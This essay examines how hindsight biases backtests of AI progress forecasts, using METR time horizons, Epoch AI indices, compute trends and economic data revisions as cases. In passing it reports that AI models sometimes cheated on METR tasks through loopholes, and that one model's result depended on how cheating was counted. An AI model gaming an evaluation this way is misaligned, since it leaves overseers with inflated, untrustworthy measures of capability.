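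When the interviewer asked whether time was simply the first measure METR tried, Rein said METR had looked at some alternatives but had "definitely" not tried everything. METR could have asked people to rate each task's difficulty, or counted how many people succeed at it. Rein expected both to reflect expertise, which other benchmarks already cover, and thought a success rate would depend too much on who attempted the tasks. People also fail for reasons that have little to do with difficulty, such as boredom or an unfamiliar tool.

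Another candidate was how messy a task is. METR had rated its tasks for messiness for its paper, and the ratings helped predict whether an AI would succeed, even after accounting for how long the task takes humans. Rein worried that people disagree about what counts as messy. One colleague would call none of METR's tasks messy, since a computer can score them all.

Rein's reasons for preferring time as a measure don't depend on the trend. Rein had been "extremely skeptical" that plotting anything against the calendar would give a robust trend, since progress depends on the haphazard decisions of a few companies. This is very different from searching through dozens of measures for the straightest line. But the trend made the measure famous, and if the points had scattered, few people would now be backtesting time horizons.

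METR's choice of subject matter affects the trend more directly. Rein told AXRP that METR concentrates on programming, cybersecurity and machine learning because the dangers it worries about most depend on those skills. Those skills are also easier to score automatically, and AI developers put more effort into them. A measure chosen for these last two reasons is likely to show faster progress than a measure of general AI ability, and Rein accepts this as a legitimate objection.

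### Which benchmarks survive

Benchmarks also drop out of the record. Ho and colleagues note that most saturate within years, and some within months. Once models score near 100%, a benchmark can measure little further progress, so researchers sensibly stop reporting it and move on to harder tests. A forecaster who extrapolated a benchmark's scores during its years of fastest improvement would soon have predicted scores above 100%. A backtest that includes only benchmarks still in use leaves out that failure.

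Selection also affects replacement benchmarks, because developers build them from tasks that current models fail. METR says it mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. It says this may bias the selection, even though it tries to make the tasks equally fair to people and AIs. AI should be able to do tasks chosen this way sooner than a random sample of equally long ones.

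When a benchmark keeps only tasks that an existing model failed, part of the early rise in scores can be pure chance. On tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose a developer runs GPT-5 once on each of 300 such tasks and keeps the ones it fails. If GPT-5 has a 50% chance of solving each mixed task, about 150 tasks remain, including the 100 it always fails and about 50 of the mixed ones. GPT-5 starts with a score of zero on this benchmark, but on a second run it would solve about 25 of the 150 tasks, or 17%. A new model no better than GPT-5 would also score about 17%, which would look like progress on a plot.

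The tests that remain in use also tend to be ones that a computer can mark, and developers can train on anything a computer can mark. METR points out that its gradable tasks would overstate real-world ability unless they were more realistic than the exercises AI companies build for training, which is hard to achieve.

### What goes into a composite index

An index such as the ECI is meant to get around saturation by combining old and new benchmarks. The underlying formula, from Ho and colleagues, predicts the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$:

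$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They filled the gaps by assuming that one number describes everything a model can do.

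Where that assumption fails, the index depends on which tests each model took. Suppose, for simplicity, that the index is a plain average of benchmark scores measuring two abilities. Coding ability rises by 1 unit a year and image understanding by 0.25. For the first two years, testers give models equal numbers of coding and image benchmarks, so the index rises by about 0.63 a year. From year 3, they use three coding benchmarks for every image benchmark. The index jumps by 1.19 that year and then rises by 0.81 a year, although neither ability is improving faster than before.

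A changing mix could therefore produce a jump and a steeper line, as Epoch AI found when reasoning models arrived. It can't be the whole explanation, because time horizons are measured on a single suite of tasks and they also began growing faster. Ho and colleagues also varied how many benchmarks a model needed to qualify, and their results hardly changed. But the assumption fails in some cases. Claude models beat their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and fell short on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models showed roughly the reverse pattern.

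The index also brings in hindsight, because it includes benchmarks nobody had written by the origin of a June 2024 backtest. One is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems released that November.

### Three measures that sped up and one that didn't

Epoch AI's 2026 backtest used four measures, including a mathematics index built from several competition-style and research-level tests, and WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. Separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models often did best.

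| Measure | Earliest forecast origin | Did progress accelerate? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | January 2024 | Yes |
| ECI | June 2024 | Yes |
| Mathematics index | September 2024 | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 | January 2025 | No, a single straight line fitted best |

An analyst who looked only at WeirdML V2 would have concluded that AI progress was steady, though all the others showed it speeding up. The date and size of the speedup also depend on the measure. Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024 on the ECI, where the growth rate rose by 90%, and to October 2024 on METR's measure, where it rose by 40%.

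Epoch AI offers two explanations for the WeirdML V2 result. One is that the benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. The other is that it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably.

If the first explanation is right, AI progress sped up on some kinds of work and not on others. If the second is right, progress on WeirdML V2 may have sped up as it did on the other benchmarks. Epoch AI could test the second explanation by limiting the other three series to the dates WeirdML V2 covers and repeating the backtest. If those series no longer showed acceleration, a short record would be enough to explain why WeirdML V2 shows none.

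The three-to-one count also overstates the evidence for a general acceleration, because the three measures overlap. FrontierMath is part of both the ECI and the mathematics index. Epoch AI warns that all three lean towards programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers have deliberately pushed for improvement, so progress on harder-to-check work may not have sped up as much.

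### The limits METR describes

In its January 2026 note, METR estimates that time horizons differ between kinds of work by orders of magnitude. They are similar for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight. At METR's original doubling time of about seven months, that gap equals three to four years of progress. For making coffee in the real world, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that the price of a job, which should roughly track the hours involved, did not correlate with a model's success, and METR doesn't know why.

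METR's horizon estimates are imprecise even within its own suite. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Using arithmetic instead of geometric means of human times would raise the averages by about 25% and all the horizons by a similar factor. The growth rate would barely change, which is why METR has more confidence in it than in any single horizon. Errors that grow with task length would distort the growth rate more, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its enlarged suite.

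The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, which raises the models' scores. When METR judged AI work as a whole instead of by automatic tests, the models scored substantially lower.

### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's own data to argue that this gap is very large. Naam converts ECI scores into METR-style horizons and compares these with the length of real tasks that AI agents complete 80% of the time inside the two companies. For the same models, the converted horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the best model on September 1, 2026, the converted horizon is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so those figures must be about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

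OpenAI has published the raw material for a check. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from September, an AI classifier judged whether coding agents had done what researchers asked, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarizes a follow-up from November 18 that gives success rates without any human help. Passing METR's logistic curve through these rates, with each group of tasks placed at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, gives rough horizons:

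| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied horizon at 50% reliability | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied horizon at 80% reliability | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon is close to Naam's 12 minutes, so the gap appears in OpenAI's own numbers. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on the tasks in METR's original suite.

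Naam's other claim, that the companies' horizons are growing far more slowly than forecast, depends on using 80% reliability. The implied horizon inside OpenAI doubled about every five months at 50% reliability, in line with METR's trend, but barely moved at 80%. Success fell less steeply with task length in October than in March, and a flatter curve pushes the 80% horizon down to very short tasks. The 80% figures are also less certain, because they are extrapolated to well below two hours, the length of the shortest tasks in the table.

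Some real requests may also be impossible to fulfil, an objection Naam discusses in an addendum. If more than a fifth were, no AI could reach an 80% success rate at any task length. The mix of tasks also changed between March and October, so The Rundown AI cautions that better choices about what to delegate could explain some of the improvement.

The other side of Naam's comparison is uncertain too. METR has no reliable measurements above 16 hours, so the 26.7-hour figure depends on the conversion from the ECI. Ho and colleagues fitted a conversion of this kind, and it explained 85% of the variation in METR's horizons among models held out from the fit. Conversions from a single benchmark explained 75% for GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 97% for FrontierMath, though with only about ten models. Predictions from SWE-bench Verified were worse than guessing the average.

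For Google, Naam cites the published documentation of the Gemini 4 Argon model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) points broadly the same way. It finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and reports that humans are still involved in the parts that AI is automating.

Results also vary within a single company. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. Either category could represent "AI research" in a trend line, and the line would look very different depending on which was used.

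### Testing a whole collection at once

Researchers who forecast technology costs face the same problem. Moore's law is famous because computer chips followed it for so long. These researchers address the problem by testing a forecasting rule on many technologies and reporting the errors for all of them.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues assembled cost and production records for 62 technologies, mostly chemicals, electronics and energy. They kept only those with at least ten years of data on both. They then backtested six proposed laws on these records. Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage with every doubling of total production, gave the best forecasts. A general version of Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, was nearly as accurate. The two performed similarly because production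 tends to grow exponentially, and when it does, both laws imply almost the same path for cost.

Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, asked how large the errors should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk, which moves by a steady amount $\mu$ each year plus a random shock of typical size $K$. A forecaster who estimates $\mu$ from $m$ past yearly changes and looks $\tau$ years ahead should expect a squared error of about

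$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from error in estimating $\mu$. The two are equal when there are five past changes and the forecast is five years ahead. The full version also allows for shocks that carry over into the next year. When Farmer and Lafond scaled each technology's errors by its own volatility, the errors of very different technologies followed nearly the same distribution. A forecaster can therefore use the whole collection to judge how far off a forecast for one technology might be.

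This largely solves the problem of the famous series. In the coin example, an analyst who tests all 64 benchmarks finds the true average miss of 2, and the two lucky ones don't distort the result.

A collection of technologies can itself be selected with hindsight. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their costs showed no statistically significant improvement, which they judged from the full records. The effect may be small, since a random walk can describe a flat cost as easily as a falling one, but the screen could remove technologies whose costs fell for years and then rose again. The ten-year minimum used by Nagy and colleagues also leaves out any technology that people abandoned quickly.

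Such a collection would be harder to build for AI. A technology's cost can keep falling for decades, while a benchmark score stops at 100%, often within a few years. Of the 38 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues combined, 20 had fewer than five models in common with METR's data. Dozens of AI benchmarks would also not be dozens of independent tests, because the same few companies' models set the records on nearly all of them. A change in how those companies train their models can change the rate of progress on many benchmarks in the same year, whereas a new way of making solar panels has little effect on the price of chemicals.

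## Choosing which models and years count

After choosing a benchmark and a curve, an analyst must decide which models to plot and which year to start from. Companies release dozens of models a year, and most are no better than existing ones, so every trend line depends on a filter. Some filters rely only on what people knew when a model came out, but others require information that arrived later. An analyst who uses the second kind is no longer forecasting from the origin, even if they exclude every score published after it.

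### Rules a forecaster could have used

The first four rows below show the ways Epoch AI prepared each series for its 2026 backtest. The last two rows show rules from research on training compute, the total arithmetic used to train a model.

| Rule | What goes into the fit | Could a forecaster use it on the day? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier at release | Each model that beat all earlier ones | Yes |
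| Named releases | Main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Yes, but the list of companies dates from 2026 |
| Daily best | The best score so far, entered once for every day | Yes |
| Interpolated daily best | Daily values on a straight line from each record to the next | No, it needs the next record |
| Citation count | Systems whose papers have over 1,000 citations | No, citations take years |
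| Off-trend removal | Everything except models far from the trend | No, it needs the later trend |

Epoch AI and METR both usually select models that were at the frontier at release. This rule works at any forecast origin, because whether a model set a record depends only on the models before it. But small measurement errors can decide which models are included. On METR's first task suite, GPT-4o set a record with a horizon of 9.2 minutes, compared with 8.5 minutes for the November 2023 GPT-4. Their 95% intervals overlap heavily, at about 4 to 18 minutes for GPT-4o and 4 to 16 for GPT-4. Claude 3 Opus, at 6.4 minutes, did not set a record, but Kwa and colleagues still included it in their 2025 trend. The rule also favors models whose horizons METR happened to overestimate, since an overestimate makes a model more likely to set a record.

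Someone also has to measure a model before it can count. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, it re-measured only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It skipped some because they had been far behind the frontier at release, a reason a forecaster could have applied on the release date. It skipped others because the public could no longer use them, and nobody knows in advance which models a company will retire.

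Named releases avoid the noise, because a version number doesn't depend on any benchmark. But hindsight still enters through the choice of companies. Epoch AI's 2024 study of training compute singled out OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta AI as leading developers, while the 2026 backtest included Anthropic instead of Meta. The two studies measured different things, so the lists needn't match. Still, an analyst who backtests from January 2024 with the 2026 list is relying on knowing that Anthropic would matter more than Meta.

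The daily series make data from a few models look like a much larger sample. With two years of daily values, a broken line needs to cut the squared error by only 2% to get a better BIC than a straight line, compared with 30% with 15 models.

Epoch AI interpolates between record scores so that frequent releases don't look like faster progress. This can leak later results into a backtest. Suppose one model scores 100 on day 0 and the next record, 120, comes on day 100. A forecaster on day 50 knows only the first score, but the interpolated series has already reached 110. A line through its first 50 days predicts exactly 120 on day 100, because the interpolated values were calculated from that later score. Epoch AI does not say whether it recalculated the interpolation for each forecast date. If it interpolated the full series once and then cut it off at each date, every forecast made between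 two records had this flaw. An analyst can avoid it by ending the fit at the latest record before the forecast date.

Epoch AI also found the acceleration under the other rules, so the interpolation can't explain it. It also checked whether its ranking of curves depended on individual models. It dropped one observation at a time (or a tenth of the days, in the daily series) and counted a rival curve among the best if it beat the winner in at least 5% of these trials. With 20 models or fewer, a rival can therefore qualify by beating the winner when just one particular model is removed.

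### Where to start the line

METR published three doubling times for its first task suite. All three fits include models up to late 2025 and differ only in their start dates. A doubling time of $d$ days multiplies the horizon by $2^{365/d}$ in a year. The fourth column shows the projected horizon two years after Claude Opus 4.5, whose measured horizon on that suite was 4 hours 49 minutes.

| Fit begins | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon two years later | Frontier models by the end of 2023 |
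|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 64 hours | 5 |
| 2023 | 165 days | 4.6-fold | 103 hours | 2 |
| 2024 | 109 days | 10-fold | 500 hours | 0 |

An analyst at the end of 2023 could have fit a trend starting in 2019, if anyone had measured time horizons then, but not one starting in 2024, because there was no 2024 data yet.

An analyst at the end of 2023 could have started the trend in 2023, but would not have found a doubling time of 165 days. The only two data points were the March and November versions of GPT-4, with horizons of 5.4 and 8.5 minutes. That is growth by a factor of 1.57 in 237 days, or a doubling time of about a year. Even this estimate is unreliable, because the intervals for the two models overlap almost completely. On METR's revised tasks, the two horizons are almost equal and the doubling time is about 16 years. The 165-day figure comes from models released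 in 2024 and 2025. A backtest with an origin at the end of 2023 can therefore fairly use the 2023 start only if the analyst accepts the poor forecast it produces.

There is good reason to start in 2023 regardless of the growth rate, because models from before then fail every task in METR's suite that takes a person more than a minute, so only the very short tasks distinguish them. The 2024 start has no such reason. Kwa and colleagues tried it in their exploratory work, got a doubling time of about three months, and judged that extrapolating from so short a period would not be robust.

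An analyst who thinks recent data matter most can apply the same rule at every origin, such as "use the last two years". At the end of 2023, this rule keeps GPT-3.5 and the two versions of GPT-4. At the end of 2025, it keeps the models released since 2024, and the 109-day figure is then a fair result. Hindsight can still affect the window's length, but the analyst can no longer move the start date to the point where the trend line bends.

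### Ten thousand perturbations

Kwa and colleagues did test how much their choices mattered. They asked when AI would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours), and recalculated the date after changing the data at random, 10,000 times for each source of uncertainty:

- They resampled the tasks, drawing a new set of the same size from the old one with repeats allowed.
- They resampled the runs, meaning the individual attempts by each AI model.
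- They resampled the models, so that any given model was missing from about a third of the draws.
- They varied the weights on groups of similar tasks and a setting of the logistic fit that limits how steep it can be.
- They multiplied each task's human time by a random factor as large as the differences between the people they had timed.

Combining all of these gave an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031, centered on late 2029. The choice of tasks and runs contributed most of the spread.

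This combined estimate did not account for the choice of start year. Kwa and colleagues repeated the analysis using only models from 2024 and 2025, which put half the probability in 2027 and early 2028. They trusted this version much less because it had only six models. By a rough calculation, the start year can move the forecast by 1.9 years, almost the width of the whole 80% interval. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, which is eight doublings short of a month. Eight doublings take 4.3 years at 196 days each and 2.4 years at 109.

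In the paper's appendix, Kwa and colleagues also used the fastest or the slowest human time for each task, removed the longest machine-learning tasks, and plotted models by estimated training date instead of release date. They gave partial credit instead of marking each attempt as a success or failure, which roughly doubled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon. They found that the trend largely held across these variations. However, they had used these checks to settle their method, so the checks are not fully independent of it.

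A sensitivity analysis can only vary the choices that someone thought to vary. Resampling draws only from METR's own list of models, so it never adds one that METR left out. METR also used the same logistic formula for every perturbed dataset, so the results all shared the assumption about task difficulty that Nguyen and Fithian later challenged. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues said in a footnote that models sometimes cheated on one task but that this did not meaningfully affect the results. By 2026, METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted cheating. Kwa and colleagues attribute most of their uncertainty to future changes in the growth rate and the gap between their tasks and real work, neither of which the perturbations cover.

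### Outliers in training compute

Research on training compute has a longer history of such choices, and enough time has passed to compare them with later data. That history starts with OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Compute had grown more than 300,000-fold from AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from October 2017. These two systems alone nearly determine the result, since 300,000-fold growth is about 18 doublings, and 18 doublings in 61 months is one every 3.4 months.

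The forecasting project AI Impacts quotes OpenAI's rule for including results in the chart. The results had to be relatively well known, have "used a lot of compute for their time" and come with enough information to estimate that compute. The second condition selects results by compute, which is the quantity the chart shows.

The trend ended at about the time OpenAI published it. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found that training compute doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after about ten doublings in the previous three years. To return to the trend, a company would have needed a training run about 100 times the size of GPT-3's.

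A year later, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, explained the failure by dividing a record of 123 systems into separate trends. Compute doubled about every 21 months until 2010 and about every six months after that. They also set apart a group of very large systems, beginning with AlphaGo in late 2015, whose compute doubled about every ten months.

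Sevilla and colleagues chose the members of this group by eye, then looked for a numerical threshold that would reproduce their choice. They settled on systems at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average of others from around the same time. That is a low bar for an outlier, because more than a fifth of a normal distribution lies above it. The average also includes systems published up to two years later, so nobody could have worked out at release which group a system belonged to. Nor could anyone have known at release whether some systems would be in the dataset at all, since one way to qualify was a paper with more than 1,000 citations. For systems from 2020 onward, which had little time to collect citations, they used their own judgment instead.

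Their doubling times depend on both the systems and the years:

| Period | All systems | Without the large-scale group |
|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 3.7 months | 4.5 months |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 4.5 months | 4.2 months |
| Whole period | 5.7 months | 5.7 months |

Setting the large systems apart slows estimated growth in the first period, speeds it up slightly in the second and makes no difference over the whole. Growth looks faster in each period than over the whole because the cut between them falls just after a run of very large systems. For all systems, the first fitted line ends at about $10^{21}$ operations and the second starts at $5\times10^{19}$, 20 times lower. A single line fitted to both periods is flatter because it has to span that drop.

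Sevilla and colleagues prefer the two-group account to a single trend that slowed down, partly because it better predicts what happened after 2017. But they chose the groups after seeing the systems of 2018 to 2022, so the account describes those systems well without having forecast them. They acknowledge that the grouping was intuitive and that they justified it afterwards, and they note that earlier analysts could not have separated the two trends because the second had only just emerged.

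### What one extreme model does to a slope

In a least-squares fit, moving one point up by $\delta$ changes the slope by

$$\Delta b = \frac{(t_k-\bar{t})\,\delta}{\sum_i (t_i-\bar{t})^2}$$

where $t_k$ is the point's date and $\bar{t}$ the average date. The effect depends on where the point lies in the record. A high point near the end makes the line steeper, a high point near the start makes it flatter, and one in the middle leaves the slope alone.

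In an invented record, the largest training run of each year uses exactly twice the compute of the year before, except that the run in year 7 uses 16 times what the trend implies, which is four doublings above the trend.

| Years in the fit | Place of the extreme run | Doublings a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | Last | 1.43 | 8.4 months |
| 1 to 13 | Middle | 1.00 | 12 months |
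| 7 to 13 | First | 0.57 | 21 months |

Without the extreme run, the doubling time is 12 months in every row. Because of that run, an analyst in year 7 would report rapid growth, while an analyst in year 13 whose plot starts at year 7 would report a slump.

AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor AlphaGo Master had this effect on real trend estimates. They came at the end of the period OpenAI studied and steepened its trend line. In Epoch AI's 2024 study, which covered the ten systems with the most compute at any given time, they made compute growth look faster before their release and slower after it. Recent growth was 3.3-fold a year with both included and 4.2-fold without them. Over five years, those rates multiply compute by about 390 and 1,300, respectively.

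When an analyst counts only record-setting models, removing an extreme one also lets in later models that had not beaten it. For 2016 to 2022, Sevilla and colleagues list seven record-setting systems with the two AlphaGo systems included and nine without them, so removing two systems added four others. The doubling time fell from 8.5 months to 7.5, and the points lay much closer to the trend line.

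### Good reasons for leaving a model out

Measurement error is one good reason to be selective about which models count. Companies often don't publish their training compute, so researchers estimate it from the hardware and the training time. Sevilla and colleagues found that two such methods could differ by a factor of two, but the error can be far larger. For AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player, an early calculation gave $2.4\times10^{24}$ operations, which would have roughly continued OpenAI's trend. Lyzhov's estimate was about $2\times10^{23}$, and it fell to $6\times10^{22}$, a fortieth of the early figure, after a reader noticed a mix-up between chips and circuit boards.

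Another good reason to leave out a model is that it is a different kind of system. Epoch AI left out the two AlphaGo systems because they play games and used most of their compute to simulate games for training data. Sevilla and colleagues found no consistent trend among game-playing systems, which supports treating them separately.

Either reason can also be an excuse for dropping an awkward point. One test is whether the analyst would have written the rule down before seeing the point. Kwa and colleagues passed this test because, before running any AI on their 71 very short tasks, they dropped those that more than one person had failed, leaving 66. Checking every compute estimate by two methods would also pass, but checking only the estimates that miss the trend line would not, because errors that happen to put a system on the line would go unnoticed.

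The case for excluding the AlphaGo systems is weaker. OpenAI's 2018 chart ended with AlphaGo Zero, so its researchers evidently thought a Go player belonged on it. The description "game-playing system trained by reinforcement learning" also fits AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, but Epoch AI names only the two AlphaGo systems as exclusions. It seems to have removed them because they were both unusual and extreme. That may still be a good reason, and Epoch AI published the growth rate with and without them, so readers can see how much the exclusion changes it.

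Epoch AI also tried a forecast from an earlier date, using only systems released before GPT-3. It found that training compute grew 3.2-fold a year among notable systems and 6.9-fold a year among the top ten by compute. Extending these rates from GPT-3's $3\times10^{23}$ operations in May 2020 to December 2023 gives about $2\times10^{25}$ and $3\times10^{26}$. Google's Gemini Ultra, released that month, used an estimated $5\times10^{25}$. That estimate lies between the two forecasts, which differ by a factor of 15 only because they count different systems.

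The current estimate in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, is fivefold growth a year since 2020 (90% interval fourfold to sixfold), or a doubling every 5.2 months. It covers the top five language models, whereas Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* defines frontier models as the top ten of any kind at release. The cut-off probably matters little, because Epoch AI found no significant difference between the top 5, 10 and 15 in a related analysis. That analysis also gave similar results for starting years from 2017 to 2019.

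Counting only language models excludes the AlphaGo systems without an outlier rule. Starting in 2020 matters more, because the training compute of language models as a whole grew 9.5-fold a year between 2017 and 2024. But a forecaster could have justified that start date in advance. Language models began far below the largest systems and caught up around 2020, after which they could no longer grow by catching up. The rule also applies to future models, so if a company trains a language model far above the trend line in 2027, Epoch AI will have to keep it in the fit.

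## Testing old forecasts on revised data

Hindsight can affect a backtest even when the analyst chooses the curve, the benchmark and the list of models in advance, because the measurements change from one data vintage (the version of a dataset that existed on a given date) to the next. Economists encountered this problem decades ago, since governments keep correcting figures such as national output for years after first publishing them.

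### Revised data in economics

In the 1980s the US Commerce Department published an index of leading indicators, which combined series that tend to turn before the wider economy, such as building permits and stock prices. Earlier researchers backtested the index on the latest revised figures. Diebold and Rudebusch (1991), in *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index*, repeated the test using only the figures the department had published by the date of each forecast, and the forecasts were substantially worse.

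Some of the difference came from corrections to the underlying statistics. The department had also changed the index's components and weights over the years, based on how the index had performed. The latest version therefore tracked old recessions well partly because its designers already knew when those recessions had happened.

To make such tests easier, Croushore and Stark (2001) built *A Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists*, a collection of quarterly snapshots of the main US series since late 1965. In *Forecasting with a Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* (2002), they found that forecast errors can look deceptively small when an analyst uses the latest data. Some revisions are large. In *Mismeasured Personal Saving and the Permanent Income Hypothesis*, Nakamura and Stark (2007) found that the US saving rate from 1965 to 1999 averaged 5.3% in first estimates but 8.1% in later versions.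 Forecasters at the time would almost always have made their income forecasts worse by adding the level of the saving rate.

The output gap is the difference between what an economy produces and what it could produce sustainably, and many economists expect inflation to rise when the gap is positive. In *The Reliability of Inflation Forecasts Based on Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, Orphanides and van Norden (2005) estimated the gap by several standard methods and used each estimate to forecast US inflation. Many of the final estimates seemed quite useful. The estimates that the same methods would have given at the time did much worse and compared poorly with simple forecasts from past inflation and output growth.

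Nobody can observe the gap directly. Economists estimate it by drawing a trend through output, and where the trend lies at any date depends on what output did afterwards, since a slump looks temporary until later data show that the trend itself has bent. In *The Unreliability of Output-Gap Estimates in Real Time* (2002), Orphanides and van Norden separated this effect from ordinary data revision by computing the gap in several ways, including these three:

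| Version of the gap | Data vintage | Observations used to draw the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | What existed at that date | Up to that date |
| Quasi-real | Latest | Up to that date |
| Final | Latest | The whole record |

The revisions were about as large as the gap itself, and they came mostly from later observations rather than corrections to published data. Re-estimating the gap at each origin, using the latest figures only up to that date, would therefore have removed most of the hindsight, while cutting off the finished series at each origin would have removed none, because that series was estimated from the full data.

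Backtests on METR's time horizons are usually quasi-real. METR estimates each AI model's horizon separately, so later models do not affect it, but the estimates use the latest tasks and formula.

### METR's new tasks

In January 2026 METR replaced its original task suite with a larger one. It removed 15 of the 170 old tasks, changed the definition or human completion time of 53 others and added 73 new ones, so 102 of the 228 tasks in the new suite are unchanged. According to METR, most of the tasks it changed or removed had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or loopholes that let a model pass by cheating. These were good reasons to revise the suite, but people often discover such faults by watching AI models attempt the tasks, so the corrected suite contains information that a forecaster in 2024 did not have.

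METR then retested 14 models. Half of them show the pattern:

| Model | Released | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 | November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
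| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The revision lowered the oldest horizons and raised the newer ones, which made the trend steeper. Over the 749 days from the November 2023 GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew 34-fold on the old estimates, doubling every 147 days, and 89-fold on the new estimates, doubling every 116 days. METR's fitted doubling time for all models since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days.

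The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but this is weaker evidence of stability than it seems. METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it used their old estimates in both trend lines, and these early points strongly affect the slope. It also measured an early GPT-4 and o1-preview with the new tasks but on the old testing software. The January series therefore mixes old and new measurements, and no forecaster could have assembled it before 2026.

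The testing software also affects the estimates. When METR ran the old tasks on its new system, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Some of this is random variation between runs, and METR attributes most of the overall change in its estimates to that variation and the change in tasks.

METR says the new horizons generally lie within the old 95% confidence intervals. The November 2023 GPT-4 is an exception, with a new horizon of 3.6 minutes, below the old interval of 4.0 to 16.1. The new doubling time since 2023 is inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days, but only by two days. METR notes that these intervals describe what could happen with an entirely fresh set of tasks, whereas the two suites overlap heavily. It concludes that the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule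 for selecting them.

### A forecast nobody could have made

Suppose a backtest has its forecast origin in August 2025, just after GPT-5's release. The forecast extends a straight line drawn on a logarithmic scale through GPT-5 and the November 2023 version of GPT-4.

| | Old estimates | January 2026 estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 159 days | 109 days |
| Forecast for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 3.7 hours | 7.2 hours |
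| Forecast for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 5.1 hours | 11.4 hours |

METR put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. A trend line fitted in August 2025 to the data available then would have forecast less than half of that. With the revised data, the same method seems to have predicted the figure almost exactly, six months ahead.

Revised data can also make a method look less accurate. For Claude Opus 4.5, a forecast from the old estimates would have been about a quarter too low, whereas the backtest on revised data is a third too high. Either way, the analyst is scoring a forecast that nobody could have made at the time.

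The old estimates also showed a smaller speed-up. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically, and concluded that progress was somewhat but not much faster than before. In METR's January 2026 data, the doubling time since the start of 2024 is 89 days, less than half the long-run figure. Part of the difference comes from models released after August, which had already lowered METR's estimate on the old tasks to 109 days. The new tasks account for the rest of the drop, to 89 days.

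Real forecasts also depended on the old numbers. In mid-January 2026, shortly before the revision, Cotra extended the long-run trend from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours. This gave a little under 20 hours for the end of 2026. Cotra raised the forecast to 24 hours because recent growth might have been faster, and put the 80th percentile at 40 hours. Extrapolating from the revised horizon at the revised doubling time since 2023 would have given about 45 hours.

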